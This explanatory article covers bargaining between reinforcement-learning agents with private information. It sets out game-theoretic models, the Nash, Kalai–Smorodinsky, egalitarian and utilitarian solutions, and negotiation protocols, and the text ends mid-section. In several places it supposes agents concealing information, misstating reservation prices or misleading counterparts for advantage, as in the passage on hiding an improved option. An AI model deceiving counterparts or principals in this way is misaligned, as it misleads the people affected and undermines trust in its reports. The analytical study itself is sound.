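# Bargaining and negotiation between learning agents with private information

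## What it means for learning agents to bargain

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle which agreement to make, as when a buyer and a seller haggle over a price or two governments negotiate a treaty. Software agents now do some of this bargaining for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests the agent serves. Many of these agents learn their behaviour by trial and error rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Each agent usually knows something its counterpart does not, such as the most its principal would pay, and may do better by concealing or misstating it.

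Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory and reinforcement learning. Game theory describes what parties do when each party's result depends on everyone's choices. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how a program can improve its choices from the rewards that follow them.

### A sale with a dollar to divide

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $1.00 for an item and a buyer will pay up to $2.00. These limits are their reservation prices. At any price *p* between them, the seller gains *p* − 1.00 and the buyer gains 2.00 − *p*. The gains always add up to $1.00. This total gain from agreeing, compared with not agreeing, is called the surplus. The price determines how the two split it. At $1.25, for example, the buyer gets 75 cents and the seller gets 25 cents.

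*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes a two-party bargaining problem by the set of payoff pairs the parties could reach by agreeing and the disagreement point, which is the pair they receive if they do not agree. In the sale, the payoff pairs from agreement form a straight line from (0, 1), where the buyer gains everything, to (1, 0), where the seller does, and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

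An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off. A sale at any price from $1.00 to $2.00 is Pareto-optimal, because changing the price only moves money from one side to the other. Walking away is not, since a sale at $1.50 would leave both better off. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out a failed negotiation but does not determine the price. The parties need a bargaining solution to do that, which is a rule that picks one agreement out of all the feasible ones.

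A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Finding one requires specifying the rules of play. Under one very crude rule, both sides write down a price at the same moment, and the sale goes through only if the prices match. If both write $1.40, or both write $1.90, neither can gain by writing a different price, so each of these outcomes is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for the seller to write $3.00 and the buyer $0.50, because the seller could then close the deal only by selling at a loss, and the buyer only by overpaying. This equilibrium is bad for both sides, since there is no sale and neither gets any of the dollar of surplus.

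*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals' preferences conflict. Both sides want to reach one of these equilibria, but they disagree about which.

### Private information as a hidden part of the state

If both limits were common knowledge, $1.50 would be a natural price to settle on, but negotiators seldom know each other's limits. A seller who knows only its own limit of $1.00 cannot calculate the midpoint, and a buyer who is asked for its limit has a reason to understate it.

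Game theorists call a party's private information its type. In the sale, the buyer's type is its reservation price. Suppose it is $2.00 with probability *q* and $1.30 otherwise, and the seller may name a single price that the buyer accepts or refuses. Asking $2.00 earns the seller a dollar with probability *q*, while asking $1.30 earns 30 cents for certain, so the seller should ask $2.00 whenever *q* exceeds 0.3. If *q* is one half, half of all negotiations end without a sale, although a sale at $1.15 would have left both sides better off.

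This is a small Bayesian game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, lists the parts of a Bayesian game: the players, their actions, their possible types, a common prior (a probability distribution over types that all players share) and payoffs that depend on both actions and types. A strategy gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each type a player might have. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as it can, on average, against the types it may be facing.

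The game theorist John Harsanyi showed in 1967 how to treat a player's ignorance of another player's private information as ordinary ignorance about the state of the world. His method adds an opening move in which chance draws everyone's type and shows each player only its own. The seller's uncertainty about what the buyer wants then becomes uncertainty about a variable that chance has already fixed. Private information is in this sense a case of partial observability, because the buyer's reservation price is a part of the state that the seller cannot see.

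The construction depends on the common prior assumption, which may well not hold here. Two companies that build negotiating agents separately have no particular reason to give them the same beliefs about how often buyers can afford $2.00. Stastny and colleagues mention differing beliefs as another way reasonable agents can come to expect different behaviour of each other.

### The partially observable stochastic game

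A Bayesian game of this form has only one round of choices, while haggling takes many rounds, and each offer changes what the other side believes. Researchers in multi-agent learning usually model this as a partially observable stochastic game, in which several agents act repeatedly and each sees only part of a changing state. The sale fits this model as follows.

| Component | Meaning | In the sale |
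|---|---|---|
| States | Everything that bears on what happens next | Both reservation prices, the latest offer, whose turn it is, whether the sale has closed |
| Actions | What each agent can do | Propose a price, accept, walk away |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions | Acceptance closes the sale; a new offer replaces the old one |
| Observations | What each agent sees | Its own reservation price and every offer, never the other's reservation price |
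| Rewards | What each agent earns at each step | At a sale, *p* − 1.00 for the seller and 2.00 − *p* for the buyer; otherwise zero |
| Policies | Each agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far | "Open at $1.80, drop ten cents after each refusal, stop at $1.00" |

Policies belong to the agents rather than to the game itself. In the formulation of Stastny and colleagues, principals choose the policies and then send them out to play, and the value of a pair of policies π to agent *i* is its expected sum of discounted rewards:

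V_i(π) = E[ r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + … ]

Here r_i(*t*) is the agent's reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much less a later reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a seller who gets $1.50 at once gains 50 cents. If the same price comes three steps later, the gain is worth 0.9³ × 50, or about 36 cents, so delay reduces the surplus even when the parties eventually agree.

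A policy must use the whole history of observations because a single offer reveals little. A buyer who refuses $1.60 may be unable to pay it or may be holding out for a lower price, and the buyer's other moves help distinguish the two cases.

A second agent makes this inference much harder. A lone agent that cannot see the whole state can replace its history with a belief, a probability for each state the world might be in, without losing anything. Garrido-Merchán explains why this doesn't work with two agents. The seller has to predict what the buyer will do next, which depends on what the buyer has seen and concluded, including about the seller. The buyer has the same problem in predicting the seller. These beliefs about beliefs continue without limit, and in general no finite summary captures them all.

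Game theorists often draw the same situation as an extensive-form game, a tree in which each branching point is a move and each path from the root to an endpoint is one complete course of play. An information set is a group of branching points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. In the sale, chance first sets the buyer's limit at $2.00 or $1.30. The seller's opening move then appears at two points, one for each limit. Both points belong to the same information set, so the seller must ask the same price at both.

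Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, showed that unrolling a stochastic game step by step produces a tree, and that every tree in which players remember what they learned and can keep track of time comes from some stochastic game. The classical tree loses information about what a player saw while waiting for its turn and which facts were public. Kovařík and colleagues therefore split each observation into a private and a public part. In bargaining, a price offered across the table is public because each side knows that the other has heard it, while the seller's guess at the buyer's limit is private even if it is correct.

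These models allow for private information but do not require it. In their experiments, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent full knowledge of the other's rewards because the learning methods they used need it. These results therefore concern disagreement over which deal to choose when neither agent's values are hidden.

### Learning against a counterpart that also learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to increase its expected discounted reward, without being told which action is right. Policy gradient methods, a common family, represent the policy as a set of numerical parameters, estimate how a small change in each would affect the expected reward, and adjust them all slightly in the direction that increases it. A selling agent might train this way on thousands of practice sales. If high opening prices tend to lead to better deals,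 it learns to open high more often.

This works well when the rest of the environment doesn't change. Garrido-Merchán proves that if every other agent keeps to a fixed policy, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem whose solution is its best response, the policy that earns most against those opponents. The condition fails as soon as the counterpart learns too. Suppose the seller finds that buyers give in after five refusals and begins to hold out. The buyer loses money as a result and starts learning to walk away after three refusals, so what the seller learned is no longer true. Standard guarantees that learning will converge no longer apply, because each agent's best response keeps changing as the other learns.

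The mix of counterparts also shapes what an agent learns. If half of the practice buyers for the earlier seller, who may name only one price, have $2.00 to spend and the rest have $1.30, asking $2.00 earns more on average, and a successful learner will learn to ask that. If only one buyer in five has $2.00, asking $2.00 earns an average of 20 cents, while asking $1.30 earns a certain 30 cents, so the same algorithm will learn to ask $1.30.

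Developers often train agents in self-play, where the agents that practise together are copies of one another or learn side by side. Agents can score very well in self-play but poorly in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs meet. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with two agents that each send one of two symbols and score a point if the symbols match. If one run settles on always sending 0 and another on always sending 1, the agents score perfectly within each run, but an agent from one paired with an agent from the other scores nothing. Under the crude matching rule for the sale, the same thing happens if one run settles on $1.25 and another on $1.75. Unlike the symbols, however, the two prices favour different sides, so each side has a reason to resist switching from the price that earns it more.

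### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor guide

Much research on cooperation between learning agents starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Baumann gives it these payoffs, with Player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each. Temptation and mistrust are the only obstacles to cooperation. It is clear what cooperation would consist of, because only one cell of the table leaves both players better off than mutual defection.

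Now cut the sale down to the same size by letting each side name one of two prices, with a deal only if the names match. The seller's gain comes first, in dollars:

| | Buyer names $1.25 | Buyer names $1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller names $1.25** | 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 0 |
| **Seller names $1.75** | 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |

Neither side gains by naming a different price from the one it expects the other to name. A seller who expects the buyer to name $1.25, for example, loses 25 cents by naming anything else. The two can still easily fail to agree if each holds out for the outcome it prefers.

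The difference matters because the best-known remedy for the Prisoner's Dilemma does not fully carry over to bargaining. When the same players meet repeatedly, a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can sustain cooperation by punishing defection. This requires both sides to agree on what counts as defection. In the sale, a seller that considers $1.75 the fair price will treat an offer of $1.25 as a defection, and the buyer will see $1.75 the same way. Two well-meaning agents can then punish each other indefinitely. Many real situations involve both a temptation to cheat and a dispute over the terms.

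### Partly allies, partly adversaries

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places strategic situations on a spectrum from those where the players' interests coincide to those where they are directly opposed, with a broad middle of mixed-motive games. Bargaining belongs in the middle because the parties share an interest in reaching a deal, but each may gain by misleading the other or breaking its word.

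The incentive to mislead limits how much talk can achieve. In the sale, a buyer with $2.00 to spend would save 70 cents if it could persuade the seller that its limit was $1.30. A seller who understands this will discount such claims, including the true ones. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel made this limit precise in a 1982 model, which Garrido-Merchán restates. A sender knows a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 and sends a free, non-binding message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, and the sender wants the receiver to land higher by a fixed amount *b*. In equilibrium, however rich the language or wide the channel, the sender can only indicate which of *N* intervals the number falls in, and *N* must satisfy 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and at 0.25 or above the messages convey no information.

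Those thresholds do not transfer directly to a sale, because a buyer wants the lowest price it can get whatever its limit, while Crawford and Sobel's sender wants a higher guess when the true number is higher. If anything, this difference makes a buyer's bare statement about its limit less believable than the statements in their model.

The risk of a broken promise can also prevent a deal, even when neither side has private information about what the item is worth. Suppose the two sides agree on $1.50, the seller ships the item, and the buyer then offers only $1.10, knowing that a return would cost the seller more than the missing 40 cents. A seller who foresees this may refuse to ship, and both sides then lose a deal they wanted.

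Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses a theory of war to explain failures of this sort. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states might fight because they cannot commit to a settlement, because they hold private information that they have incentives to misrepresent, or because the stakes cannot be divided. Clifton discounts indivisible stakes, using an example from another political scientist, Robert Powell. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 20. If they fight, they get 40 and 20 on average. If they instead award the territory by a lottery with the same odds, they get 60 and 40 on average, so both are better off.

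The lottery works only if the countries agree on the odds and the loser then hands over the territory. Private information can prevent them from agreeing on the odds, and if they can't commit to the result, the loser may keep the territory. Clifton therefore treats private information and the inability to commit as the most plausible of Fearon's explanations. Both problems also affect the sale.

### Where the research programme came from

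Clifton wrote his agenda, published in January 2020, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict. The agenda concerns very powerful future AI systems, whose failed negotiations could be disastrous. It also raises the possibility that software could change the bargaining problem, since programs may be able to inspect one another's workings or bind themselves in ways that people cannot.

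Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, reached similar questions from a broader starting point later that year. They argued that AI research had concentrated too heavily on contests such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They sorted papers by keyword, a method they describe as a rough proxy, and found that about 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

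Because of this imbalance, the methods that produced superhuman game players don't guarantee competent negotiators. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can play its part of any equilibrium and do equally well whichever equilibrium the opponent is playing. In the sale, however, a seller playing its part of the $1.75 equilibrium gets nothing if the buyer is playing its part of the $1.25 equilibrium.

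The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, has made hidden information one of its priorities. Its funding call, *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, describes such asymmetries as "a prime cause of cooperation failure". The call separates uncertainty about what other agents will do from uncertainty about what they privately know, and invites work on ways for agents to reveal and verify private information under chosen conditions. In November 2026 the foundation held a seminar on how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce each other.

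In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues predicted that machines would often act for particular people. Deployed agents now trade for people, and Anthropic has run marketplace experiments on how well they do it. Their principals bear the cost of a poor bargain, and a principal who sees only the final price may be unable to tell that a better one was available.

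## Choosing what counts as a good agreement

Many agreements can be Pareto-optimal, so a principal who wants to judge one better than another has to choose a bargaining solution. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing a solution by its axioms, the properties a good solution ought to have. He listed four and proved that exactly one solution has them all. Other theorists have since rejected some of his axioms and arrived at different solutions.

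Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that a solution can be read as describing how rational parties would settle or as advising how they should. A developer mostly needs the advice, as a target for training and a standard for judging results.

### Four solutions and a game that separates them

Let u₁ and u₂ be the two parties' payoffs from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs at the disagreement point. A party's gain is then u − d. Let a₁ and a₂ be the highest payoff each party could get from any agreement that leaves neither side worse off than no agreement.

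| Solution | What it maximises |
|---|---|
| Nash | (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The smaller of (u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) and (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) |
| Egalitarian | The smaller of u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂ |
| Utilitarian | u₁ + u₂ |

In the sale, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give a price of $1.50. The utilitarian solution does not pick out a single price, because the gains add up to $1 at any price.

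The solutions give different results in a game from Stastny and colleagues. Two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, Player 1 gets 4 and Player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, neither gets anything, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The players may also choose between B and S by tossing a coin that both can see. If the coin selects B with probability *p*, Player 1 gets 2 + 2*p* on average and Player 2 gets 2 − *p*.

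The total, 4 + *p*, is largest when *p* is 1, so the utilitarian choice is (4, 1). The smaller payoff, 2 − *p*, is largest when *p* is 0, so the egalitarian choice is (2, 2). The Nash product is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which peaks at *p* = ½. A fair coin therefore gives the Nash solution, (3, 1.5). It also gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because the players' highest possible payoffs are 4 and 2, and the fair coin gives each player three quarters of their highest.

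Much of this conflict would disappear if the players could pay each other. They would then choose B for its total of 5 and divide it between them. An even split would give each player 2.5, which is better for both than (2, 2). The choice of solution matters most when the players cannot use money to transfer payoffs.

### What the axioms decide

All four solutions treat the players impartially, so that swapping the players' labels simply swaps their payoffs. They differ on three other axioms.

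Scale invariance requires that the agreement stay the same when one party's payoffs are expressed in different units. Suppose Player 1's payoffs are halved, as if it had switched to a larger currency unit. The two agreements become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the game is now symmetric. Any impartial solution that picks a single Pareto-optimal point must choose the fair coin, which gives (1.5, 1.5), or (3, 1.5) in the old units. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide here because both are scale-invariant. The change of units moves the egalitarian solution from (2, 2) to the coin toss and turns the utilitarian solution's choice of B into a tie.

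Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the chosen agreement stay the same when agreements that were not chosen are removed. Suppose a regulator forbids any outcome that gives Player 1 more than 3. The fair coin's average of (3, 1.5) is still allowed, and the Nash solution stays there. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (2.57, 1.71) because Player 1's highest possible payoff has dropped from 4 to 3.

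Resource monotonicity requires that new opportunities never make a party worse off. Suppose the players discover an improved version of B that pays (4, 1.4). The Nash solution moves to that agreement, and Player 2's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.4, even though the only change was to improve B in Player 2's favour. An agent representing Player 2 would therefore have a reason to hide the improvement. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both players gain, reaching (3.25, 1.625).

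| | Scale invariance | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Resource monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | Yes | No | In part |
| **Egalitarian** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Utilitarian** | No | Yes | No |

Stastny and colleagues say without qualification that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies resource monotonicity. Kıbrıs states more exactly that, under this solution, new opportunities cannot hurt a party as long as they leave the other side's best possible payoff unchanged.

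The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ when no change of units makes the game symmetric. In one example, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the frontier runs flat from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and then falls in a straight line to (2, 0). Player 1 can get up to 1 without lowering Player 2's payoff, but each unit beyond that lowers it by one unit. The Nash solution is (1, 1), where the product of the two payoffs reaches its maximum of 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (4/3, 2/3), which gives each player two thirds of its best possible payoff.

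A defender of (1, 1) can start from a larger, symmetric game in which the players divide 2 units in any way they like. The obvious answer there is an even split. Removing every agreement that gives Player 2 more than 1 produces the present game, and since nobody had chosen those agreements, removing them shouldn't change the answer. A defender of (4/3, 2/3) can reply that (1, 1) gives Player 2 its maximum possible payoff and Player 1 only half of its own. They disagree about whether a player's maximum possible payoff should affect the agreement even when the player won't receive it.

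### The case for each solution

Results that don't rely on the axioms also support the Nash solution. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of haggling, two players take turns proposing a split, and both lose from delay. Kıbrıs recounts a later proof that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. He also describes a game by Eric van Damme in which each side names a bargaining solution, and when the two conflict, neither side may receive more than its own solution would give it. For a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both to name Nash's. These results favour the Nash solution as a prediction of what patient, well-informed players will agree to, but they provide little evidence about whether it is fair.

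The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives parties equal relative improvements, suits those whose prospects differ greatly. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats fair machine learning as a bargaining problem, contrasts it with the egalitarian solution, which gives equal absolute gains. The drawback of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that a party benefits from having, or appearing to have, a very good best case, even if nobody expects it to happen.

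The egalitarian solution protects whoever gains least, and it gives no party a reason to hide a better option. Taken literally, it can also be wasteful. If (4, 1) were the only agreement, making the gains exactly equal would mean throwing away three of Player 1's four units. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by limiting the choice to Pareto-optimal outcomes.

The utilitarian solution produces the most total value, which appeals to parties that will bargain many times and expect to be on the favoured side about equally often. It ignores the disagreement point, so it can select an agreement that leaves one party worse off than walking away. Kıbrıs notes that one can fix this by considering only agreements that both sides prefer to disagreement.

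*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) remarks that no axiom is universally accepted, and the examples above suggest why. The axioms still help rule out some agreements. Stastny and colleagues compare an agreement worth (15, 10) with one worth (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, but no impartial welfare function favours the second, which has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for the worse-off party. People can still reasonably disagree over cases like (4, 1) against (2, 2), and agents built to follow different solutions may then fail to agree.

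### Bargaining over policies

The same solutions apply to learning agents, which follow policies rather than pick a payoff pair from a list. The values V₁(π) and V₂(π) of a pair of policies π replace u₁ and u₂, and the disagreement payoffs become the values each agent would expect if bargaining failed.

Policies can also replace the coin. In a repeated version of the B-or-S game, the players can alternate between B and S, starting with B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the B rounds count slightly more because they come earlier, and the players' discounted average payoffs per round are about 3.05 and 1.47, close to the Nash solution.

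The difficulty is computing the solution when there are many policies. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, take a finite collection of policies for each player and look for the best probabilities over all their combinations. The Nash product is awkward to maximise because it is not concave, so a method that always moves uphill has no general guarantee of reaching the top. They therefore maximise its logarithm:

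log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂)

The logarithm rises whenever the product does, so the same probabilities maximize both. Each expected payoff is a weighted average, which is linear in the probabilities, and the logarithm of a positive linear function is concave. The sum of these logarithms is therefore concave, so every local maximum is a global maximum.

The Nash solution balances the parties by giving more marginal weight to those that gain less. A small increase in a party's gain raises the sum of logarithms by that increase divided by the party's current gain, so at (4, 1), an extra hundredth of a unit counts four times as much for Player 2 as for Player 1. *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (2026) uses the same weighting to balance several learning tasks.

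Projected gradient ascent finds the maximum in small steps. At each step, it calculates how fast the objective would rise as each combination's probability increases, and adjusts the probabilities in proportion. The results may not be valid probabilities, so the method replaces them with the nearest set of values that are non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose the players begin at S, with payoffs of (2, 2). The slope for B is 4/2 + 1/2 = 2.5, and the slope for S is 2/2 + 2/2 = 2. A step size of 0.4 moves the probabilities of B and S from 0 and 1 to 1.0 and 1.8, and the projection brings them back to 0.1 and 0.9. Further steps shift more probability to B until the players reach the fair coin, where both slopes equal 2 and the method stops.

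Li and colleagues prove that the best point found after *t* steps falls short of the maximum by at most

u_max × N × √M / (κ × √(*t* + 1))

where u_max is the largest payoff, N the number of players and M the number of policy combinations. The remaining quantity, κ, is the least that any player gains over disagreement under any combination, and the proof requires it to be positive. In other words, every deal must beat no deal for everyone. If the combinations are just the two matched choices, κ is 1, and the bound comes within 0.1 of the maximum only after 12,800 steps. The bound is very cautious for so small a problem.

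The condition on κ is strong. If mismatched choices count as combinations, some combinations yield no gain and κ is zero. The same happens if any two negotiating policies never reach a deal. The logarithm is undefined at zero, and its slope becomes enormous near zero.

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) works around a related optimisation problem by replacing each gain *x* with the softplus function, (1/κ) log(1 + e^(κ*x*)), where κ now controls sharpness. When κ is 10, a gain of 1 stays almost exactly 1 and a loss of 0.1 becomes a gain of about 0.03, so the logarithm remains defined. A developer still has to check the final agreement, because the formula now gives a finite score to outcomes that are worse than disagreement.

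The proof also assumes that the players can coordinate their choice of policies, as they do with the shared coin. If each player tosses its own coin, their choices match only half the time, and their average payoffs are 1.5 and 0.75. Expected payoffs then involve products of the two players' probabilities, and Li and colleagues warn that the objective may no longer be concave.

### Two principals who share one agent

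Two principals might build one agent to act for both, instead of each having their own. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what policy such an agent should follow when its principals differ in both their aims and their beliefs about the world.

If they have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected payoffs. This is a result of John Harsanyi's, and the utilitarian solution is the case of equal weights. With different beliefs, Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if, after each set of observations, it maximises

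w₁ × P₁ × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[u₂]

for some pair of starting weights w₁ and w₂. P₁ is the probability that Principal 1's beliefs gave to the observations so far, taking the agent's own actions as given, and E₁[u₁] is the payoff Principal 1 expects from here on. The second term does the same for Principal 2. The agent judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to the principal who better predicted what it observed.

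Suppose the shared agent must choose between payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2) for the two principals after seeing whether a market rises. Principal 1 puts the probability of a rise at 0.8, Principal 2 puts it at 0.2, and each starts with a weight of 0.5. If the market rises, the new weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted payoff is 3.4 for (4, 1) and 2 for (2, 2), so the agent chooses (4, 1). If the market falls, the weights are reversed and the weighted payoff of (4, 1) is 1.6, so the agent chooses (2, 2).

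Principal 1 expects 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 from this policy, and Principal 2 expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. Both prefer it to the fair coin, from which they expect 3 and 1.5, because the policy is in effect a bet and each believes the odds are in its favour.

In Critch's example, a robot can split a cake between Alice and Bob or give all of it to one of them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's sensor will show red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will show green. If the robot gives the cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. No policy with fixed weights does as well for both.

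Critch argues that the principals must accept shifting weights or forgo an improvement that both want. This is true if each judges the policy by its own beliefs, but their expectations cannot both be right. If red and green are actually equally likely, Alice and Bob average 15 each, less than each would get by splitting the cake. In the market example, if the chance of a rise is 50%, the averages are (3, 1.5), the same as with the coin. A principal who suspects that its model is poor has good reason to refuse the bet or to insist on a minimum weight.

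The shifts also compound. If the principals expect each month's market to be independent of the last, two rises in a row make the weights 16 to 1, and five make them 1,024 to 1. The losing principal then has almost no influence and a strong reason to try to shut the agent down. The arrangement therefore depends on a commitment that becomes harder to keep as the weights shift further.

Critch lists further limits. The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but a principal should change its mind if it learns that its counterpart has better information. The theorem also doesn't give the principals a reason to report their beliefs honestly, and it doesn't determine the starting weights. An agent that serves only one principal also satisfies the condition, so the principals still have to bargain over the weights with their fallback payoffs in mind. Weights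 alone may not identify an agreement. With shared beliefs and weights of 1/3 and 2/3, every lottery between the payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2) has the same weighted sum.

### Whether anyone can know the payoffs

All these calculations take the payoffs as given. A critic can object that nobody can compare one party's satisfaction with another's, and that the parties may lie about their own.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions largely avoid the objection about comparing utilities between parties. They are scale-invariant, so they depend only on how each party ranks agreements and gambles over agreements. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a divide between solutions that treat utilities as meaningless numbers and those, including the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, that give them a concrete meaning such as willingness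 to pay. Treating utility as willingness to pay is reasonable for two companies trading goods, but much less so when a dollar matters far more to one side than to the other.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that how each party ranks the agreements, without any numbers, is not enough to choose a good agreement between two parties. Kıbrıs explains that the only solutions based on rankings alone give everything to one party or always choose disagreement. The result covers solutions that use only the set of possible payoffs, so a method that also uses the content of the agreements can avoid it. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* studies a mediator who learns only the direction in which each party would like to move the agreement.

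Lying is harder to deal with. Kıbrıs shows that the Nash solution gives less to a party that dislikes risk. If the buyer in the sale values a gain at its square root, the Nash solution gives it 33 cents of the dollar rather than 50, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 38. The buyer can recover the even split by pretending not to mind risk. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved in 1979 that under the Nash solution each party does best to appear as tolerant of risk as it can, whatever the other does. When the parties are dividing a single good, they end up with equal shares. This kind of lying does fairly little harm, but the proof assumes that each party knows what the other wants and that only attitudes to risk are secret.

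Reservation prices are a more serious problem. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $2, a seller would accept as little as $1, and they split the reported surplus evenly. If the buyer claims a limit of $1.30, the price falls to $1.15 and the buyer gains 85 cents instead of 50. If the seller also exaggerates and claims to need $1.70, the reported limits leave no surplus to divide, and the two miss a sale worth a dollar to them in total. Solutions for hidden types have to build a reason for honesty into the rules of negotiation, and none of the four formulas does this.

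## Fixing the rules of negotiation and calculating what private information costs

A protocol is the set of rules that determines who may make an offer, when, and what happens after a refusal. It affects how the parties divide the surplus and how often they get any. Economists have calculated both effects for simple cases. They have also proved that when neither side can be sure a deal is worth making, private information generally makes the parties lose some of the possible surplus under every voluntary protocol.

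### Three protocols when the limits are known

A take-it-or-leave-it protocol, in which one side names a price and the other accepts or refuses, favors the side that names the price. If the seller knows that the buyer will pay up to $2.00, it can ask $1.99, and the buyer still does better to accept than to refuse.

In the Nash demand game, two players claim shares of a total at the same time. Each receives its claim if the two claims add up to no more than the total, and otherwise both get nothing. Any two claims that add up to exactly the total form an equilibrium, so each player benefits from correctly guessing the other's demand. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) describes agents that play the game repeatedly and learn to predict an opponent's demands from its earlier ones.

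Alternating offers reward patience. In the model of Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, a player who refuses an offer makes the next one. Let the surplus be 1, *d* the players' common discount factor and *x* the share that a proposer gets. A responder who refuses will get *x* in the next round, which is worth *dx* now, so it accepts *dx* and refuses anything less. The proposer offers exactly *dx* and keeps the rest:

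x = 1 − dx, so x = 1/(1 + d)

With *d* = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.526 and the other player about 0.474. In the sale, the price is $1.53 if the seller proposes first and $1.47 if the buyer does.

This derivation assumes that every proposer gets the same share. A short proof, which Rasmusen (2001) traces to Avner Shaked and John Sutton, shows that no other result is possible if the players make only threats they would carry out. Let *M* and *m* be the largest and smallest shares a proposer can get in any such equilibrium. A responder never accepts less than *dm*, so *M* ≤ 1 − *dm*. It always accepts more than *dM*, so *m* ≥ 1 − *dM*. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives *M* − *m* ≤ *d*(*M* − *m*), and since *d* is less than 1, *M* and *m* must be equal.

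If the players have different discount factors, a proposer with *d*₁ facing a responder with *d*₂ gets (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂). With *d*₁ = 0.95 and *d*₂ = 0.9, the proposer gets 69 per cent. Rubinstein shows that if each player loses a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage, a first proposer who loses less per round than the responder takes everything, however small the difference.

In all these cases the possibility of delay sets the price, but the players agree in the first round, so something else must explain slow and failed negotiations.

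### Sealed offers with hidden limits

Now suppose that the two sides' reservation prices are drawn independently and uniformly from $1 to $2, and that each side knows only its own. Let *v* be the buyer's reservation price and *c* the seller's, both measured in dollars above $1, so that each lies between 0 and 1. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a game in which both sides submit sealed offers. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers.

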